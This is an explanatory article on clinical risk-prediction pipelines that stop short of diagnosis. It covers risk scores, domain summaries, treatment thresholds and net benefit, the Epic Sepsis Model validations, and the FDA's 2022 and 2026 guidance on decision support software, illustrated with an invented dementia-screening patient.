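# Clinical risk prediction that leaves the diagnosis to clinicians: scores, domain summaries and the yes/no decision

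## From patient record to decision: the parts of a risk-prediction pipeline

Clinical risk prediction means using what a clinic already knows about a patient to estimate how likely they are to have or develop a condition. Long before they used computers for this, doctors worked on paper with clinical prediction rules, which turn three or more findings from a patient's history, examination or tests into a probability (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*). Newer tools run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, medicines and notes. Some use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, to read the notes.

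Some risk-prediction systems stop before a diagnosis. They output a structured summary of the patient's record or a risk score, a number that expresses how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. A clinician then makes the yes/no judgement, though sometimes the output goes to a downstream model instead. How much the clinician or model has left to judge depends on choices throughout the pipeline, and designers make several of them long before anyone sees the output.

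In an invented example, a group of clinics has 10,000 patients over 65 with no dementia diagnosis, 500 of whom have undetected cognitive impairment. Software reads all 10,000 records. Real programmes work with similar groups. In *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025) tested the eRADAR algorithm at two American health systems, on patients aged 65 and over without documented dementia. They estimate that about half of people with dementia, and 90% of those with mild cognitive impairment, have no diagnosis.

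Mrs K., who is 78, is one of the 10,000. In March a doctor noted her daughter's remark that Mrs K. repeats questions. Mrs K. collected her blood-pressure tablets seven weeks late and missed two appointments. A depression screen in May was negative. Her record contains no cognitive test.

### From record to action

The first step, extraction, turns the record into separate facts. Coded fields are the easiest to extract. eRADAR uses structured data of this kind, mainly dementia-related symptoms, patterns of healthcare use and risk factors for dementia (*Patient and caregiver perspectives on a tool to increase recognition*). Free text is harder to process but often contains information that codes miss. In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of decline in the records of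 older adults whose cognitive tests were normal. Scanned paper is harder still. The system in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) runs two LLMs on each form and sends disagreements to a human annotator. Its end-to-end accuracy on cognitive tests was 88%.

Extraction also requires choosing how to record missing data. Software can store Mrs K.'s missing memory test as "normal" or "unknown", and that choice affects every later step. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) uses the LLM to classify each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code to do the scoring.

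Next, the pipeline may gather the facts into domain summaries, each a structured account of what the record contains on one clinical area, such as memory or daily function. As is typical of designs that stop before a diagnosis, *EHRSummarizer* (2026) instructs its LLM to use set sections, include only information from the record, name the areas where information is missing, and avoid diagnostic or treatment recommendations. *CHORAL* (2026), which uses patient-generated data, assigns a separate LLM agent to each domain. A coordinating agent drafts a joint assessment, and each domain agent then reviews the claims about its own area, under instructions to preserve real differences between domains instead of forcing agreement. This matters for Mrs K., whose memory entry is worrying but whose mood entry is not. A summary that merged the two into "probable early dementia" would already contain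 the verdict. In *CAREAgent* (2026), the verdict even comes before the summary, because the summarising agent first assigns the patient's day to one of six condition categories and only then picks the template for the text.

The next step is to compute a risk score. In logistic regression, the classic method, each finding *x* has a weight *b*, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)), where the constant b₀ sets the starting level. Developers estimate the weights from past patients whose outcomes they know. A good score is also calibrated, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Asking an LLM for a probability is different. *Cerebra* (2026), on a system for assessing dementia, includes the prompt that the system's developers used for a comparison LLM. The LLM has to give a number between 0 and 1 for the future risk of dementia, but the prompt defines 0.6 as "very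 likely dementia now" and 0.8 as "almost certainly dementia now". An LLM that follows this scale picks a verdict and reports it as a number, and nothing in the scale ties 0.6 to 60 in 100 patients developing dementia.

A threshold is the score above which someone acts or labels the patient positive. Medicine has long used two thresholds, and *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises the model of them that Pauker and a colleague published in 1980. In that model, the doctor does nothing below the test threshold, treats without further tests above the treatment threshold, and investigates in between. Where to set a threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so it is a decision about care as much as about statistics. The statistician Frank Harrell goes further in *Classification vs. Prediction*, calling classification a "premature decision" in many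 settings because whoever sets the threshold has already judged how bad each error is on behalf of the person who must decide.

The next step is display, where a team can make a system more directive without changing the underlying model. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a system for kidney and pregnancy care. In early interviews, clinicians rejected bare risk scores because they didn't show how the illness had developed. The final screen shows the patient's risk over time, the factors that most influenced it, a comparison with other patients, and a diagnostic recommendation written by an LLM. A designer could have supplied the missing context without adding the recommendation.

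The last two stages are deciding and acting. The final decision is the yes/no judgement on diagnosis, test or treatment that changes a patient's care, and one pipeline can involve several such decisions. In the eRADAR trial, the algorithm largely determined who was tested, because patients had to score in the top 15% to be eligible for an invitation to a "brain health" visit. The primary care provider then followed up and made diagnoses at their own discretion.

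A pipeline can take the decision away from an LLM without giving it to a clinician. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), the LLM only extracts facts from the record, and fixed rules then apply a clinical guideline to reach a decision. *DiAbot* similarly couples an LLM with a decision tree for dementia screening. Both designs make the reasoning easier to inspect, but whether a person still decides depends on how the result is used.

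A prediction leads to action only if someone receives it and knows what to do with it. Julia Adler-Milstein, a health informatician, told Live Science (*Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*) that flags fit into clinical work if they are accurate, reach the right member of the care team and lead to a clear next step. *Increasing Dementia Detection in Health Care Systems* (Dublin, Barnes and Ling, 2024) describes two ways to provide that step: inviting patients to a visit, as with eRADAR, and sending the primary care provider the results and next steps for evaluation through the EHR, as in the D Cubed study.

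### Nine outputs for one patient

What the clinician receives depends on where the pipeline stops. *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools* divides decision support into managing information, focusing attention and recommending actions. It places all predictive tools at the third level, which is too coarse here, because a bare probability and an automatic referral leave a clinician with very different amounts of work. The table ranks outputs more finely by how much they leave the clinician to decide, from most to least.

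| Output | What Mrs K.'s doctor would receive | What the doctor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | March: daughter reports repeated questions. Tablets collected seven weeks late. Two missed appointments. No cognitive test on file. | Which facts matter, and everything after that |
| Domain summary | Memory: daughter reports repeated questions. Daily function: late refill, missed appointments, reasons unknown. Mood: negative screen in May. Language: no information. | How serious each area is |
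| Domain scores | Memory concern 2 out of 3; daily function 1 out of 3; mood 0 out of 3; language unscored. | Whether the pattern amounts to impairment |
| Overall probability | 22% chance of undetected cognitive impairment. | Whether 22% is enough to act on |
| Risk tier | High risk. | What a high-risk patient needs |
| Flag | A coloured mark beside her name. | What lies behind the mark, and what to do |
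| List of options | Cognitive test; medicine review; blood tests; ask again in six months. | Which option to choose, or whether to look beyond the list |
| Single recommendation | "Arrange a cognitive assessment." | Whether to agree |
| Automatic order | An appointment for a cognitive assessment, already in the diary. | Whether to cancel it |

A domain score rates one clinical area, separately from any overall verdict. A risk tier is a band, such as low, medium or high, set by applying thresholds to a score. A flag marks a patient whose score exceeds a threshold, without specifying an action.

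The order is only a rough guide to influence. A list of facts that left out the daughter's remark would influence the doctor more than an accurate estimate of 22%, and the doctor would have no way to notice the omission. Real products also combine outputs from different rows. *MERIT* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a primary care tool that gives doctors both a summary of the patient's cognitive status and suggestions for what to do next. Expert raters gave the summaries 4.0 out of 5 for correctness and the decision support 3.9. These ratings measure opinions of the text, not whether doctors who saw the suggestions still weighed the summary for themselves.

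### Assistive and directive output

Assistive output shows a prediction without a recommended action, while directive output recommends an action, with or without the prediction. Cowley and colleagues take the distinction from Reilly and Evans, who separated prediction rules from decision rules in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006). A prediction rule gives the clinician a probability, on the assumption that accurate predictions will lead to better decisions. A decision rule is meant to change what the clinician does. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018), Kappen, van Klei and colleagues use "assistive" and "directive" to describe how a model's result is presented, and note that the assistive format leaves more room for clinical judgement.

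Reilly and Evans also used the difference between prediction rules and decision rules to set how much evidence a rule needs. In the levels of evidence that Cowley and colleagues adapt from them, clinicians may rely on a rule's predictions once researchers have validated it in varied settings. Turning it into a decision rule requires an impact analysis, a study showing that its use improves care. By that standard, a hospital that adds "refer to memory clinic" to a well-validated score has created a decision rule that needs its own impact analysis.

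Papers disagree about whether risk tiers are assistive or directive. *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* (Wallace, Smith and colleagues, 2011) gives the Wells score for deep-vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, as its example of an assistive rule, although the score sorts patients into high (75%), moderate (17%) and low (3%) probability. Its directive example is the Centor score for sore throat. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules*, by contrast, treats cut-points such as "low or high risk" as a way of making a directive decision rule. Under the definitions above, a tier or a flag is assistive as long as no action comes with it. If Mrs K.'s clinic has a standing policy of referring every high-risk patient, the words "high risk" work as an instruction, even though the software is the same.

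### Measuring errors, by software and by people

Three measures describe how well a yes/no result matches the truth. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

*An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* compares a search of 525 older adults' records for relevant diagnosis codes and dementia medicines with a full chart review, which found dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 45 of them. The published percentages correspond to these counts: the search identified 27 of the 45 (sensitivity 60%), correctly excluded 471 of the other 480 (specificity 98.1%), and flagged 36 people in total, 27 of them correctly (positive predictive value 75%).

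Positive predictive value is lower when a condition is rarer. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity, run on the 10,000 invented patients, would correctly flag 300 of the 500 with impairment and wrongly flag about 180 of the 9,500 without it, giving a positive predictive value of about 62%.

Sensitivity can also change with the test records. Researchers at Mass General Brigham built an LLM system that screens clinical notes for cognitive concerns. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI System Screens for Cognitive Impairment* reports 91% sensitivity on a balanced sample. Live Science reports about 62% on a sample closer to ordinary care, in which a third of the records showed a concern. The lower figure also depends on who decides which records are true cases. When the software and the original reviewers disagreed, an independent expert agreed with the software 58% of the time.

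People also make errors when using these tools. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated suggestions, leads to overreliance and also to missed problems, as when a doctor stops asking about memory because no flag has appeared. Such errors are hard to count. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians often follow part of a suggestion, and that a wrong diagnosis from a system may still prompt a useful test.

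### Reasons for stopping early, and objections

Supporters of leaving the diagnosis to clinicians argue first that the person accountable for a diagnosis should be the one who made it. They also hope to limit overreliance, since clinicians can't accept a wrong verdict if the system doesn't give one. Keeping the stages apart helps auditors check the facts, the score and the decision separately. Records are also incomplete. Only 52% of the 584 real case reports that Vera Zúñiga examined contained enough information to determine the patient's risk category.

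Critics answer that advice without a recommendation may do less for patients. Kappen and colleagues report better outcomes with a directive version of a tool whose assistive version had not improved them. Leaving the final decision to human judgement may also reduce accuracy, since Dawes (2002), in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, counts roughly 150 studies in favour of statistical rules. Critics also worry that clinicians could become "liability sinks", a term Zhu and colleagues borrow for clinicians who are responsible for a system's errors but lack the means to understand or prevent them.

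## Who sets the yes/no threshold

A 22% chance of undetected impairment may justify a short memory test for Mrs K. but not a lumbar puncture, and a patient who would rather not know might refuse both. To turn the probability into a yes or no, someone has to weigh the harm of missing a case against the harm of testing or treating a person who is well. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that nobody could use a model to make a decision without knowing whether a predicted risk of 40% was high or low. Any risk score that affects care therefore has a threshold, whether a doctor applies it during a consultation or a programmer set it in the software.

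### The treatment threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition. Compared with leaving the patient alone, acting brings a benefit *B* if they have the condition and a harm *H* if they don't. The expected gain from acting is *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*, and the gain from doing nothing is zero. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to:

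*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, *t*, where "treatment" means any action, including a further test. Only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters, so nobody has to measure either one in absolute units. If finding a true case is worth nine times the harm of a false alarm, *t* is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equal, *t* is 50%.

The formula goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing first. It has two thresholds, which both depend on the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks. A test is useful only if its result could move the patient across the treatment threshold. The National Academies illustrate this with an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal.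 A doctor who would treat at 76% anyway has no reason to order the test. Likewise, a risk score is not useful if it could never change what the doctor does.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, which is 95% if doctors miss the cancer, 15% if they find and treat it, and 5% if they operate on a benign tumour. The benefit of treating a cancer, *B*, is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of operating on a benign tumour, *H*, is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

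In the same data, a purely statistical rule that minimises the number of misclassified women gives a different threshold, 31%. This rule gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unneeded operation, though nobody involved may have intended that judgement. At 31%, the model detects 88% of the cancers with a specificity of 85%. Lowering the threshold to 6% raises detection to 98% but reduces specificity to 61%.

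Better treatments also lower the threshold. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents heart attacks but in 1% of patients causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it does more good than harm only in patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. A threshold written into software can therefore go out of date even if the model's predictions remain as accurate as before.

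### Two cut-offs for the same 10,000 patients

Suppose the invented clinics are choosing between two cut-offs for flagging patients. A cut-off of 0.10 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, so it correctly flags 400 of the 500 patients with impairment and wrongly flags 1,425 of the 9,500 without. A cut-off of 0.30 has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 96%, so it correctly flags 250 and wrongly flags 380. Mrs K., at 22%, is flagged only with the 0.10 cut-off.

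Which is better depends on what happens to the people with flags. Net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, brings this into the comparison:

Net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and *N* is the number of patients. Vickers and colleagues compare the last term to an exchange rate because it converts false positives into the number of true positives they cancel out. At *t* = 0.10 the rate is 1/9, so nine unneeded tests cancel out one detected case. At *t* = 0.30 the rate is 3/7, so about 2.3 unneeded tests cancel out one detected case.

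| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at *t* = 0.10 | Net benefit at *t* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on scores above 0.30 | 250 | 380 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Act on scores above 0.10 | 400 | 1,425 | 0.024 | −0.021 |
| Act on everybody | 500 | 9,500 | −0.056 | −0.357 |

A net benefit of 0.024 is equivalent to finding 24 impaired patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. The lower cut-off therefore suits a short memory test, which is cheap and does little harm to people who didn't need it. When the same model is used to decide on a costly or risky work-up, where *t* might be 0.30, the lower cut-off is worse than doing nothing, and the higher one is the better choice.

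The clinics could also put the choice to their doctors without algebra. Lowering the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.10 finds 150 more patients with impairment and flags 1,045 more without it, or about seven extra false alarms for each extra case. Doctors who would accept seven unneeded memory tests to find one more patient should prefer the lower cut-off. The two cut-offs break even at a *t* of about 13%.

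Since people disagree about the threshold *t*, researchers often plot net benefit across a range of values, called a decision curve. The sensible range depends on the action. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% for prostate biopsy, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. For opioid misuse screening, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses a range from 5% to 50%. These calculations work best with a calibrated score, since a patient whose 40% risk is shown as 4% will fall below almost any threshold.

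### Thresholds in tiers, colours, alerts and worklists

A product sold as "score only" may still contain a threshold that determines part of the decision. Risk tiers are the clearest example. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. Nearly 70% of the patients in its "high risk" group survived to leave hospital, and the researchers warn against using that threshold to limit or withdraw treatment. A doctor who sees only the words "high risk" of death cannot tell that most patients in that group survive.

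Colour bands group scores just as tiers do, though the person who chose them may have thought of them as graphic design. If a screen shows every score from 20% upwards in red, Mrs K.'s 22% is red and a neighbour's 19% is amber, although their risks hardly differ. Wynants and colleagues object to this loss of information, which can lead to different treatment for people just either side of a threshold.

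Alert rules take up staff time. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where a score above the threshold triggers an alert that interrupts the nurse and prompts clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick team meeting about the child. The team still chooses the treatment, but the threshold partly determines which children get a huddle.

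Staff workload may matter as much as harm to patients when a hospital sets a yes/no threshold. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes the replacement for an alert that failed because it produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The team set the new alert's threshold at 0.05 to avoid alert fatigue, and its sensitivity was 76% against a target of 80%. That may well have been the right compromise, since an alert doesn't help patients if everyone ignores it. But it meant deciding to miss some septic patients, and a nurse who saw only the alerts would not know that anyone had made that decision.

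A worklist's threshold is the score at which staff stop working down the list. If the invented clinics have 630 appointments and fill them from the top of the list, they have adopted the 0.30 cut-off, because 630 patients score above it. Hiring another nurse would lower the threshold, even if nobody's view of harm and benefit had changed. A rule like eRADAR's top 15% would select 1,500 of the 10,000 patients, which implies a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.30.

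In *Classification vs. Prediction*, Harrell defends this kind of ranking in marketing. An advertiser who can afford to reach a fixed number of people picks the most likely buyers and doesn't need to classify anybody. The argument also applies to a clinic whose number of appointments really is fixed. It no longer applies once the clinic treats the cutoff as a medical label and records the 631st patient as "low risk" because it ran out of appointments.

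### A vendor's score and a hospital's threshold

Epic Systems supplies the score for the Epic Sepsis Model, and hospitals choose the threshold. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic released the first version in 2018 as part of its EHR software, which had 42% of the American acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold.

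In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using about 38,500 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at a score of 6, the threshold Michigan Medicine had adopted from within Epic's suggested range. Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%, with alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and other data the company reported. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

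According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It said each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user. Epic was right in principle. Wynants and colleagues stress that a model has no single sensitivity, because sensitivity changes with the threshold. But a higher threshold could not have caught any of the two-thirds of septic patients whom the alerts missed, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

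A threshold chosen locally can also be mistaken for a property of the model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two Texas emergency departments, cites a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at "standard alerting thresholds". Those are the Michigan figures, measured at the threshold that one health system had adopted.

The first version of the score was also criticised for using antibiotic orders as a predictor, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that researchers suspect some of the model's data encodes clinicians' own suspicions. To that extent, the score repeated the doctor's own judgement. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports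 that the Michigan researchers also objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. It defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, which Epic called the current international consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, each of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations were still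 on the original.

The 2021 results are therefore a poor guide to the current version, but the problem of choosing a threshold remains. To compare the four health systems, Wong and colleagues looked for the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
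| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |

Michigan would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would face many more false alarms if they used Michigan's threshold of 14. Even these figures may overstate the model's performance, because the alerts were live during the study and some may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that count as evidence of suspected infection under Sepsis-3.

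The scores also run from 0 to 100, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score means a higher risk and is not an absolute probability. A hospital that works out a treatment threshold of 10% therefore can't just set the alert at 10. It first has to find which score corresponds to a 10% risk among its own patients.

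Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version silently in three Massachusetts hospitals, without local retraining. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Counting each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. By the net benefit formula, alerts at that rate are worthwhile only for a hospital that would accept more than six false alerts to catch one case. But clinicians receive alerts throughout a stay, and when the researchers assessed each prediction separately, the ratio rose to 24 to one.

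Many hospitals respond by muting repeat alerts. A mute acts as a threshold too, because no score is high enough to reach the clinician while it lasts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for separate predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They explain that an early false alert silences later ones, closer to the time when sepsis begins. The study is a preprint from one regional system, and retraining would probably improve the results, but it gives hospitals a good reason to test the threshold and the mute together, as staff will experience them.

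### One threshold for everyone, or one for each patient

The argument for individual thresholds is that patients want different things. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) call built-in thresholds in diagnostic AI ethically problematic because patients differ in how they view false positives and false negatives. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with school-age children who wants any lethal cancer found early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. The same risk could reasonably lead to a biopsy for the first man but not the second. Harrell concludes that anyone who must make a yes/no classification should do so at the point of care, when they know what is at stake for the patient.

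One objection to individual thresholds is that they reflect clinicians' preferences at least as much as patients'. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors are more conservative and others more aggressive. If Mrs K.'s doctor acts at 10% and the doctor in the next room acts at 30%, whether she gets a memory test depends on which doctor she sees. Her own wishes count only if somebody asks about them. Patients confident enough to push for a test may also get one at a lower predicted risk than other patients, and a common threshold protects against that.

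Individual decisions can also harm other patients. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists for specialists are long, each false positive delays care for someone who needs it. A doctor and patient who choose a threshold of 5% between themselves have little reason to count that delay, whereas a hospital can include it in *H*. Wynants and colleagues also accept that emergency care often leaves no time for deliberation, and that risk groups tied to recommendations help there.

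Harrell's advice is hardest to follow in screening. Mrs K. hasn't come in to ask about her memory, and the clinics can't interview 10,000 people about their attitude to false alarms before deciding whom to invite, so they have to pick one threshold for everyone. Mrs K. can act on her own preferences only after she is invited.

Institutions do get thresholds wrong. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that guideline writers favour memorable round numbers, which make care more uniform but put some patients at extra risk when the best threshold lies elsewhere. Expert bodies also disagree with each other. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the accepted risk thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease. The US Preventive Services Task Force then raised the threshold in its own guideline, but it was still too low, according to analyses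 that Wynants and colleagues cite. Outsiders can challenge these thresholds because they are published, but they can't check the calculations behind a doctor's private habit or a vendor's default that a hospital never reviewed.

A single, published threshold is the better choice for deciding whom to invite, provided the clinics record the harms and benefits they assumed, who approved the figure and when they will review it. At later steps, especially risky ones such as a lumbar puncture, doctor and patient can talk, and for that they need the probability as well as the flag. Wynants and colleagues recommend something similar where a guideline already gives a threshold, since comparing it with the patient's own risk can open a discussion of the options. Mrs K.'s doctor could tell her that the clinic offers a memory test to anyone above 10%, that her own estimate is 22%, and that she is free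 to say no.

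## Legal responsibility when software gives a score

Showing Mrs K.'s doctor only a score, such as "22%", does not guarantee that the software will escape regulation or that the law will treat the doctor as the one who decides. For several years, American regulators were more willing to leave software unregulated if it listed treatment options than if it gave only a probability. The European Union's highest court has ruled that a probability can itself be a decision. If Mrs K. later sued over a missed diagnosis, a court would also ask whether her doctor responded reasonably to the score.

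### Four criteria for unregulated software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include software meant to help with diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software for health professionals from this definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. The right-hand column applies these criteria to the invented clinics' score.

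| Criterion | What the software must do | Mrs K.'s 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Avoid medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, and patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors | Meets it, because the software reads codes and notes. Adding brain scans would change that. |
| Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about the patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Probably meets it, if accepted sources support the relevance of late refills and missed appointments |
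| Recommendation | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Uncertain, because it depends on how the FDA treats risk scores |
| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it | Depends on what the doctor can see behind the number |

Small changes to a product's inputs can change whether it counts as a device. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that uses a pattern is a device. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings also count as a pattern in the FDA (2026) examples, even if the software takes them from the EHR.

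The exclusion is also limited to software for advising health professionals, so the clinics could not rely on it for a feature that sent messages directly to Mrs K. about her risk.

### Risk scores before and after January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the recommendation criterion narrowly. Software failed the criterion if it gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which the agency took to include a risk score for a specific disease or a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. Mrs K.'s 22% would therefore have made the software a device, and a flag beside her name probably would have too.

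The agency's reason was automation bias. It argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a single output as correct than to accept one item from a list. A list of options, ranked or unranked, therefore met the criterion.

Device regulation was awkward for developers who gave only a score in order to leave more to the doctor. Software that gave a list of options could avoid regulation even though it left the doctor less to judge, but software that gave only a probability could not.

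Lawyers for industry objected. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that the FDA went beyond the statute, under which the only test is whether software supports or provides recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticizes the agency for citing only a 2004 aerospace paper on automation bias. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but researchers have since tested automation bias directly on clinicians, in experiments covered later.

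The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that corrected some leftover wording about urgent decisions. The new guidance no longer contains the sentence about risk scores. A specific output or directive still fails the recommendation criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples of this policy, called enforcement discretion, include several risk scores.

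| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of patient data | Meets the recommendation criterion | Meets it |
| List of options | Meets it | Meets it |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails it | Some examples fall under enforcement discretion |
| Single recommendation | Fails it | Fails it, with enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Sepsis alarm | Fails it | The FDA still lists it as a device |

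Buyers can easily come across the FDA's older position in *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, a one-page summary of the 2022 guidance. It lists risk scores and disease probabilities among the outputs that make software a device.

### Future risk and risk in the next 24 hours

Two examples in the 2026 guidance show which risk prediction programs the FDA now intends to regulate. The first program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. The second program has the same functionality but predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, and the FDA intends to regulate it.

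The second program might be just as accurate as the first, but it gives the doctor less time to think. A doctor who sees a raised long-term risk can repeat the blood pressure reading, question the estimate and discuss treatment at the next visit, but one who sees a high risk for the next 24 hours may have to send the patient to hospital at once. The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias and leaves too little time to review the basis for the output.

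Under the same guidance, the long-term program is also regulated if it adds genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. A vendor could therefore lose the benefit of enforcement discretion through an update that doesn't change what appears on the screen.

Many clinical scores predict events that are more than 24 hours away but not in the distant future. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA does not specify which time frames qualify. In the FDA's other examples, estimates of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant fall under enforcement discretion. Software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure is a device, but that example gives no time frame. A developer with a score for readmission within 30 days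 would have to argue from whichever example seemed closer.

The law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not define how developers should judge whether "only one option is clinically appropriate." The phrase makes sense for a program that recommends one antibiotic, but not for one that gives a probability, because a 22% risk is not a course of action. The FDA nevertheless uses its cardiovascular score as an example of software that gives a single appropriate recommendation.

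None of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion closely matches Mrs K.'s score, which estimates whether she has an undetected condition now. One example is software that suggests treatment plans for cognitive impairment, but only for patients already diagnosed with it. Another is software that presents a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, which isn't the case at 22%. The clinics' vendor could argue for enforcement discretion, since a memory test isn't urgent and the inputs are ordinary, but it could not promise the clinics that the FDA would agree.

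### Enforcement discretion and exemption

Even law firms blur the difference between software that is exempt from the device definition and software that is under enforcement discretion. Cooley writes that software that gives a single recommendation can be "non-device" software, and McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* describes such software as both exempt and under enforcement discretion. The FDA's text supports only enforcement discretion.

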